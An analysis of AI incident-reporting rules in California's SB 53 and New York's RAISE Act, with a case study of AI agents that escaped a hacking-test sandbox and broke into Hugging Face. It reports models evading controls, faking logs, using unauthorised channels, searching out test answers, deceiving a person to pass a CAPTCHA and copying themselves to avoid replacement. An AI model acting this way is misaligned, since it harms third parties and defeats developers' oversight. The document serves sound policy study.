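# Incident reporting and whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: early warning and state capacity

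## The two laws and the claims made for them

California and New York have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. Both laws require companies to tell the state when something goes badly wrong, a duty that is familiar in aviation and medicine but new in AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and signed its final version on 27 March 2026. SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn of danger, which the RAISE Act does not.

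Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans. Incident reports and employee warnings instead go to officials, largely in confidence, so their value depends on what those officials learn from them and what they can do in response.

New York's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company has had to file anything there. All the evidence about how these duties work in practice comes from California and covers less than a year.

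### From a veto to two laws

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a failed bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have required developers of large models, and the companies supplying the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Developers would also have needed the ability to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them. It would have had nine members appointed by the governor and the legislature, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

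The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system ran in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical study of where the technology was heading. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

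That main complaint looks odd given that SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also picks out models by computing power and adds a revenue test that narrows the heavier duties further. SB 53 does demand less of companies than SB 1047 would have, and it drops the shutdown requirement. It also drops the board that SB 1047 would have created as a dedicated regulator, so incident reports go to an existing agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

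*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published on 17 June 2025, between the veto and the new law. Newsom had asked three academics to lead the study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The report endorses no bill and draws much of its argument from history. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying to spread doubt about it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company's public statements contradicted them. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argue that the people who build a product know the most about its dangers but also have a financial interest in it. They therefore favour "trust but verify", which means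 relying on developers' expertise while building independent ways to check their claims.

Those ways include protections for whistleblowers and what the study calls adverse event reporting, a system in which companies must (and users may) report harms that appear once a technology is in use. Such a system needs a clear definition of what to report, an agency with the staff to read and investigate reports, and a way to address under-reporting, because compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory. The study recommended starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, since broad criteria elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find among irrelevant ones, and widening the list with experience.

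Given this advice, a narrow first version of SB 53 is not in itself a sign of bad faith. But California enacted the first half of the advice more fully than the second. The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of a reportable incident.

Senator Scott Wiener acted on the study within weeks. Until then, SB 53 had combined whistleblower protections with a plan for a public computing cluster. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* records that on 9 July 2025 he added a duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. At that stage, the reports were to go to the attorney general, and the bill protected contractors as well as employees.

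According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators made several changes over the next two months of negotiation to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower provisions and made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential. They also limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, which bears more directly on early warning than the other changes. However, they broadened the definition of a catastrophe, from more than 100 deaths in a draft the committee had examined earlier to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in the final law.

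New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, then negotiated changes with Governor Hochul through a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill on condition that legislators later change it. Hochul's opening offer copied SB 53 almost verbatim, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's 15 days, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services to run the law. They gave up a ban on releasing unsafe models and a duty to report when a company believes a threat is imminent. The deal also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025).

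Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The legislature passed the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, in the spring of 2026. The amendment postponed this to 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026).

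### Who must report, and what counts as a catastrophe

The two laws use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to, so coverage can start before a model is finished. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

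Both states require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face a civil penalty for failing to do so. This limit appears in the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and in New York's text. A start-up with billions in investment but little revenue could train a frontier model and fail to report an incident without facing that penalty. New York's sponsors wanted to define coverage by computing cost instead of revenue, partly to cover such companies and partly to reach Chinese developers with lower revenues, but Route Fifty lists this among the provisions they lost. New York's law also applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

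The phrase that carries most of the weight in both laws is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
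- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Both laws then exclude information that a model gives out if someone could find it in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model of this kind. They also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model made no material contribution to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage under either law.

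The definition leaves out some serious harms. Fifty separate frauds of $30 million each total $1.5 billion, but they are not one incident. If a criminal steers a model by hand through an attack on a hospital, the attack falls outside the second item on the list, which covers only what a model does without real oversight. Excluding such cases keeps the law focused on the worst dangers, as the California study advised. It also narrows the duty to report, because two of the four kinds of reportable incident refer back to the definition.

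### Why a government would want to be told

The most obvious reason is that officials see only what companies publish, and companies publish little about some of the things that matter most. In a 2024 transparency index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, major developers scored an average of 31 percent on how they reduce risks and 15 percent on the effects of their models once in use. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to observe from outside. Both laws therefore require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

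The other reason is that problems can become harder to fix over time. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 and that compromised 5 to 10 percent of all machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years. Policymakers responded to individual incidents but didn't address the underlying structure, and the flaws were locked in by the time the internet had become commercial. On this view, a state should have people and procedures in place before it badly needs them.

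New York's timetable gives an idea of how long that takes. Hochul first signed the act in December 2025 and signed the final version the following March. The office that would run it still had no name when the law firm Davis Polk described that version. Companies' duties start in January 2027. If there are no delays, the office's first annual report will come out in January 2028, more than two years after the first signing.

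The cost is harder to estimate. Bommasani and colleagues argue that incident reporting is comparatively cheap, because an agency mostly waits for companies to submit reports. But they also cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the federal cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. Both can be true if receiving reports is cheap and understanding them is expensive, which seems likely. A state that spends only enough to receive reports could then learn very little from them.

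### Two claims and a rival

Supporters make two claims for these laws that are easy to confuse. The first is that the laws provide early warning, meaning that officials get information before serious harm occurs, or before the information is public, in enough detail to act on. California's legislature included this claim in the statute, finding that prompt reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to dangerous new capabilities. New York's legislators copied the sentence but shortened that phrase to "monitor effectively".

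The other claim is about state capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise, legal powers and routines that let a government act. On this view, the first version of a law matters less than what is later built on it. Brookings presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence base for future regulation. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Cuéllar, Li and Chayes wrote more cautiously that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their study, in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly, described SB 53 as "merely a first step".

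Either claim could be true without the other. An office might receive no useful report for three years and still train the staff who handle a crisis in the fourth. Or an alarmed engineer might reach the right official in time, even if the state has built no capacity.

A view opposed to both is that the duties are formalities. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. If so, the state will learn of a hidden incident in much the same way as everyone else. The California study acknowledges a related worry, "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change. Brookings, though broadly favourable, asks whether companies' published reports will become boilerplate.

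Counting reports will not settle the matter. An empty inbox at Cal OES is what one would see if nothing serious had happened. It is also what one would see if serious things had happened outside the definitions, or if companies had decided to keep quiet. Telling these apart takes more specific tests:

1. **Do important events fall within the duty?** If an incident alarms the whole industry and no company has to report it, the early-warning claim has failed for that incident, however promptly the company publishes its own account.
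2. **Do reports arrive before the news does?** Fifteen days is a long time in a story that journalists are already chasing. Seventy-two hours is better, though still no help if the clock starts only after people have been hurt.
3. **Do they carry usable detail?** Both states require a reporting form that covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. An official would need to be able to decide something on the strength of it.
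4. **Can staff assess them?** Someone has to know whether a company's description is plausible, and what to ask next.
5. **Did later action rest on them?** New bills, investigations and emergency measures count in favour of the laws if officials drew on reports or on the offices that receive them. If officials drew on newspapers, the laws deserve less credit.

The fifth is the hardest for outsiders to apply, because both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and California's law does not require Cal OES to produce its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

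## Which events must be reported

Both laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident". SB 53, in the copy that AGORA publishes, lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.)
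2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to conditions set out below.

New York's final law has an identical definition, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

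Gluck's chart summarizing this list wrongly adds "loss of property" to the item on loss of control and omits the exception for evaluations from the item on deception. An earlier version by Gluck (2025) contains the same two mistakes. The statute often does not require a company to report an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) that did great financial damage without injuring anyone, though a reader of either chart would think it did. The phrase "loss of property" probably comes from a draft of SB 53 that counted damage to property.

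Stolen weights, catastrophes and loss of control must be reported only if they have caused harm, but the amount of harm required differs a lot. For stolen weights and loss of control, one bodily injury is enough, even a minor one. For a catastrophe, the text is unclear. The natural reading is that the harm must reach the scale in the definition of catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). But if a terrorist used a model's expert help to release a nerve agent and injured ten people, the attorney general could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised, only less badly than it might have.

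The act also does not define "loss of control". An agent that keeps running after its developer orders it to stop would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers an agent that causes destruction by following a careless instruction, since one could just as well blame the person who gave the instruction.

The theft of model weights becomes reportable only when someone gets hurt as a result. A developer may notice the theft, but it has little means of seeing what the thief does with the weights, so it may learn of an injury months later or never.

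### When a model deceives its developer

Deception is the only category that requires no harm, so the claim of early warning rests mostly on it. It also has the most conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The model is a frontier model.
- It actually uses deceptive techniques. Being capable of them is not enough.
- It uses them against its developer. Lying to a customer or a stranger does not count.
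- The deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It happens outside "the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
- It happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The exception for evaluations covers only tests meant to bring out "this behavior", which is deception aimed at the developer's controls. It does not apply when a model hides its actions from its developer during a coding benchmark, a test of its knowledge of biology, or ordinary training. In less clear cases, such as a hacking test that rewards stealth, a company could argue that the test is also designed to elicit deception.

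Some exception of this kind makes sense. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described several models misbehaving in tests in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to have impaired vision when asked whether it was a bot. In another experiment, a model that was due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor. Neither would be reportable under SB 53, because GPT-4 deceived a stranger rather than its developer, and the other model was in an experiment on this sort of scheming. If such results were reportable, the companies that tested their models hardest would file the most reports, which would give them a reason to test less.

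The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply. The act gives no baseline for judging an increase in that risk, and its definition includes a 50-casualty threshold and a requirement that the harm come from a single incident. A developer that catches a model switching off a log must decide whether the episode shows that mass casualties or billion-dollar damage have become materially more likely. Few episodes would qualify on a strict reading, but a generous reading would include any serious attempt by a very capable model to escape monitoring, because monitoring is one of the main protections against what such a model could do. The developer makes this judgement first and has an interest in finding that the episode doesn't qualify.

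### Five cases

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tested the definition in practice. Hypothetical cases show the definition's limits more clearly because their facts can be changed one at a time.

| Event | Reportable under SB 53? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A spy steals a frontier model's weights. No one is hurt. | No | Theft of weights counts only if death or bodily injury results. |
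| An agent built on a frontier model escapes its developer's control and causes $200 million in damage. No one is hurt. | No | Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the damage is too small for a catastrophe. |
| An agent built on a frontier model is running factory machinery. Its operator loses control of it and a worker's arm is broken. | Yes | Loss of control caused a bodily injury. |
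| A frontier model gives a terrorist group expert help with a nerve agent. Police arrest the group before it releases anything. | No | No harm has resulted. |
| During a test of its hacking skill, a frontier model forges logs to hide its actions from its developer's monitoring. | Yes, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The test was not designed to elicit deception, so the exception does not apply. |

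Small changes to the facts would reverse several of these answers. If the $200 million failure had also injured one hospital patient, the developer would have to report it. If the escaped agent had hidden its plans from its developer's monitoring, the episode might count as deception, regardless of the damage. If the hacking test had been designed to see whether the model would forge logs, the developer would not have to report the forgery.

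The foiled nerve-agent plot matters most for early warning, and here the committee seems to have expected more from the law than its text requires. The committee's September analysis says that developers must notify law enforcement immediately of a critical incident, and gives as an example "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". Read literally, the statute doesn't cover that case until the weapon harms someone, because the urgent duty also applies only to critical safety incidents. SB 53 wouldn't oblige companies to call the police before then, though most presumably would.

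### Wider definitions

Earlier bills looked for a rise in risk and did not wait for harm. SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024):

- a model acts by itself in a way that no user requested;
- weights are stolen, misused, released by accident or accessed without authorisation, or they "escape";
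- technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses a model without authorisation to cause or enable critical harm.

"Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill added "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which left the definition somewhat open-ended.

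The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 adopted most of this. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), it defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or an incident giving "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The second category covered much the same four kinds of event as SB 1047, according to Gluck's 2025 chart. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

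Under that version of RAISE, the theft of a dangerous model's weights would probably have been reportable on the day the company discovered it. The agent that caused $200 million in damage would probably have been reportable too, if its escape showed that something much worse could follow. The foiled nerve-agent plot would have had a good chance of counting as unauthorised use. The broken arm might not have qualified, because one factory accident isn't necessarily evidence of a greater risk of mass harm. SB 53 is therefore narrower in most respects, but not all. New York gave up its definition in the negotiations with Governor Hochul.

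The European Union's AI Act also starts from harm, but it counts more kinds. A "serious incident" under the Act leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also asks them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. The $200 million failure would count as serious harm to property, and the stolen weights would count under the Code. It is doubtful that the foiled plot would count, even under the EU's rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and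 International Studies, concludes that no current US state law covers as many models, risks or kinds of harm as the EU's rules.

The Federation of American Scientists has suggested a broader system that would collect reports of confirmed harms and of situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous capabilities.

### How SB 53's list shrank

SB 53 itself once had a wider list of reportable events. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes that month's draft and the committee's proposed changes. The bill was almost in its final form by September.

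| Event | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, alteration or theft of weights | Any unauthorised case | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any case outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
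| Reaching a danger threshold | The first time a model reaches one set in the developer's own safety plan (proposed by the committee) | Not included |

The July draft also allowed a catastrophe to result from either a single incident or a "scheme, or course of conduct," which could have included a long series of frauds by one model.

The committee's proposed threshold provision would have changed the law's character most, because companies would have had to report to the state when a model first crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities, even if nothing had gone wrong. The committee's analysis quoted two warnings that companies had already published. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks, and that later versions might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully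 helping novices create known biological threats.

Some of that information still reaches officials in other ways. Large developers must describe their thresholds in their published safety plans, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send Cal OES regular summaries on internal use. But these disclosures come on a schedule or with a release, so a company can know for weeks that a model has crossed a threshold before it has to tell anyone.

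The July analysis also records the objections that legislators were trying to address when they narrowed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the definitions vague and contradictory. They said developers could not report incidents in systems that other companies built on their models and controlled. They asked legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" and to allow time for investigation. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, feared that companies would be investigated for what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". The year before, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber's news service, had also called SB 1047's reporting duty unreasonable and vague.

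Making incidents reportable only if they cause harm addresses the complaint about vagueness but not the one about other companies' systems. A death or injury can be shown to have happened. But if a customer loses control of a developer's model and the customer's product then injures someone, the developer may still have to report an event it knows little about.

In July the committee wrote that the reporting system aimed to identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". It repeated the sentence in September, although legislators had since added the harm requirements to the list of reportable incidents. It also repeated that SB 53 and RAISE defined incidents similarly, which was much less true by then. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis prepared for the floor vote, was closer to the bill's text, describing reports of incidents "that have materialized".

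### How high the bar should be

The best argument for a high reporting threshold is that an office that received a report of every minor mishap would struggle to find the few that mattered. AI agents often make mistakes, and the July draft set no minimum for property damage. The committee's amendments defined property to include intangible property, so an agent that evaded its controls and deleted a customer's files might have counted. To avoid too many reports, the California study recommended starting with a short, tightly defined list. Even Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill and supported the wider draft, praised the draft's "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents".

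The argument about the burden on companies is weaker, because SB 53 covers only a handful of them, most very rich, and the required form is short. Deciding whether to file is probably more work than filing. Under a broad duty, engineers and lawyers would have to review every odd episode and decide whether it demonstrably raised the risk of mass harm, possibly while the company was still trying to contain it.

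A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty, so it has a fair claim to know in advance what it must report. Injuries are easier to establish than increases in risk. But the need for legal certainty doesn't justify every cut. Whether someone has stolen a model's weights is also a question of fact, which can be answered without forecasting a catastrophe. Legislators could have kept theft on the list without a harm requirement and dropped the vaguer "unauthorized access", which might include an employee opening the wrong file. They could also have set a minimum for property damage, say $10 million, instead of removing property from the loss-of-control item. Either change would have kept out most trivial reports.

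The main objection to the high bar is that it mostly captures events the public would learn of anyway. If a model helps kill 51 people, the police, hospitals and reporters will know about the deaths long before Cal OES receives a report. The same goes for a billion-dollar cyberattack. For early warning, a government needs to hear about the theft, escape or foiled plot that came first, and SB 53 doesn't require most of those to be reported.

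This objection is largely right, but it overlooks two things. First, people may know about an injury without knowing that AI played a part in it. A broken arm in a factory looks like any other industrial accident unless the developer reports that its model had stopped obeying commands. Such a report is useful even after the harm because it gives investigators a cause they might otherwise miss. Second, officials can learn of incidents in the deception category that nobody outside the company knows about. How much they learn depends on how companies interpret the condition about catastrophic risk.

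Companies may report more than they must. SB 53 encourages them to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, a provision that New York left out, according to Gluck. But the provision uses the same definition of an incident, so it doesn't cover near misses.

Only California's legislature can add to the list of incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers that tolerable for a state that passes hundreds of bills a year. The group argues that a federal law would need to let an agency change which incidents companies must report, because Congress can take years to update a statute even when its members agree.

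## The first test: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack it, and OpenAI didn't find out until days after the attack had ended. No one was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so the case shows how California's definition applies to a serious failure that falls short of a disaster.

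### What happened, and who noticed

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model that it never meant to release. The models got past their restrictions, reached the internet and searched for the test answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

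The trouble had started weeks earlier. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, together with Hugging Face's own statement, gives this sequence:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board that agents had set up, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
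- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
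- **16 July:** Hugging Face told the public.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity inside its own network.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected that activity to the attack on Hugging Face and informed the company.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company had detected it earlier that week and reported it to law enforcement. The company knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model powered them. According to DW, co-founder Clement Delangue later said that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

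When OpenAI (2026) admitted its part on 21 July, it said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but gave no date. The August report shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and that it was triggered by the agents' behaviour inside OpenAI's own network, not by the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. The people who handled the July outage did not understand why the messages between agents mattered, although another team had seen some of them in May.

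OpenAI eventually published a great deal about the intrusion. In late July, according to Fortune (2026), it added details to its first post and Hugging Face issued a 23-page report. On 26 August, OpenAI released its technical report alongside an independent study by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that investigate the behaviour of AI models. But OpenAI limited the study's scope. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The study therefore does not establish what OpenAI knew and when, which is information needed to determine when a reporting deadline began.

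### Applying the definition

Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) checked the incident against SB 53's definition in July, soon after OpenAI's admission. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require harm, because no one had been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. For the remaining kind, deception of the developer, they found every condition they examined uncertain. The reports published in August change some of these answers.

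Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might just have used every means available, and nothing public at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, the METR study later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but it may not be enough, because the deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Faking a log to fool the security team clearly meets that condition, but faking one to get a better score may not.

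**Was it outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?** It probably was. The test was meant to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that its designers had planned for an attack on a real company. The exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception in question, though some news coverage treated it as much broader. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED also describes a test that comes closer to an exempt one, in which a researcher dared an early form of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed environment. The exception would also be hard to apply to some of the unauthorised messaging at OpenAI in May, which took place during training.

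**Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most capability improvements. They also thought an intrusion with limited damage was a long way from mass casualties.

The opposing argument is also reasonable. The statute's list of catastrophic risks includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The agents did both, though on a far smaller scale than the definition requires. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and said current models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

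Whether the event qualifies depends largely on what "demonstrates" means. If an event can qualify by revealing that the danger is greater than people had thought, OpenAI's own description largely meets the condition. If the event itself must have brought a catastrophe closer, it probably doesn't qualify. The wording also seems to require that the deception demonstrate the risk, and the most alarming part of this event was the hacking rather than the deception.

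The case for a duty to report is stronger after the August reports than it looked in July, but still far from certain. Arnold and Llerena's more general criticism also stands. A company often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or what an incident implies about future risk, until it has investigated. They argue that reports should help produce that information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it before reporting. They would require companies to report incidents that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose security failures. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later.

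### California's answer

State officials were more definite. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at Cal OES, told the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. An agency spokesperson told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

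That is true, but it does not explain why this incident fell outside the law. The theft of OpenAI's customer records by criminals would have been an ordinary cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. Here the company's own models carried out the intrusion, and they had escaped its control, which is one of the dangers SB 53 names. Cal OES can't add kinds of incident to a statute, and Snow's conclusion is plainly right for the three kinds that require harm. On deception, though, Snow gave a firm answer to a question that Arnold and Llerena had found open, and did so 16 days before the METR study came out. Another company in OpenAI's position could now cite that testimony as a reason not to file.

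Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said more broadly at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that none of the leading companies had reached the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. By her account, legislators had knowingly set the thresholds above anything that had happened so far. By the following summer, OpenAI was describing an event below those thresholds as an "unprecedented cyber incident". SB 53 therefore gave the government no early warning of this event, unless OpenAI chose to tell the state anyway. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED does not report which ones.

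### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the intrusion because it had several triggers. He had an interest in saying this, since he was running for Congress and had made AI safety a prominent issue, but the bill's text largely supports him.

Two of SB 1047's four kinds of incident fit the case closely: a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither would have required showing that the agents deceived anyone.

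SB 1047 would still have required showing that the incident increased the risk of critical harm, and lawyers would have argued over whether it did. The bill's definition of critical harm included at least $500 million in damage from conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told KQED that a foreign state doing the same thing would probably have broken US computer crime law. OpenAI could have replied that a hack with limited damage is little evidence about the risk of a $500 million one. But that argument would have been awkward given its own public statements, and SB 1047 did not require the increase in risk to be "material", as SB 53 does. Wiener is probably right, though all the triggers in his bill depended on the same uncertain judgement about risk.

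The July 2025 draft of SB 53 made loss of control reportable if it damaged property, and legislators had received a proposal to count intangible property. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised servers and replace stolen credentials. Under that wording, these losses would have given OpenAI a strong reason to report the incident without having to forecast a catastrophe. Legislators removed property damage from the loss-of-control item less than a year before the intrusion.

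Some critics of the veto go further and suggest that SB 1047 could have helped prevent the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the bill would have allowed work to start on mandatory audits and obliged companies to take further precautions. This claim is harder to judge. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. An outside auditor might have noticed that the tests lacked such monitoring, but an annual audit could also have missed it.

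### When a report would have been due

If the intrusion had been reportable, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have run from its discovery. New York's 72-hour limit was not yet in force, but applying it to the same dates shows what a shorter deadline would have changed. The result depends heavily on which moment counts as discovery.

| What OpenAI knew | Date | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
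|---|---|---|---|
| A team had seen unauthorised messaging and internet access | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Responders had traced an alert to the hacking test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Unusual activity had set off a new alert | 19 July | 22 July | 3 August |
| The activity was linked to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

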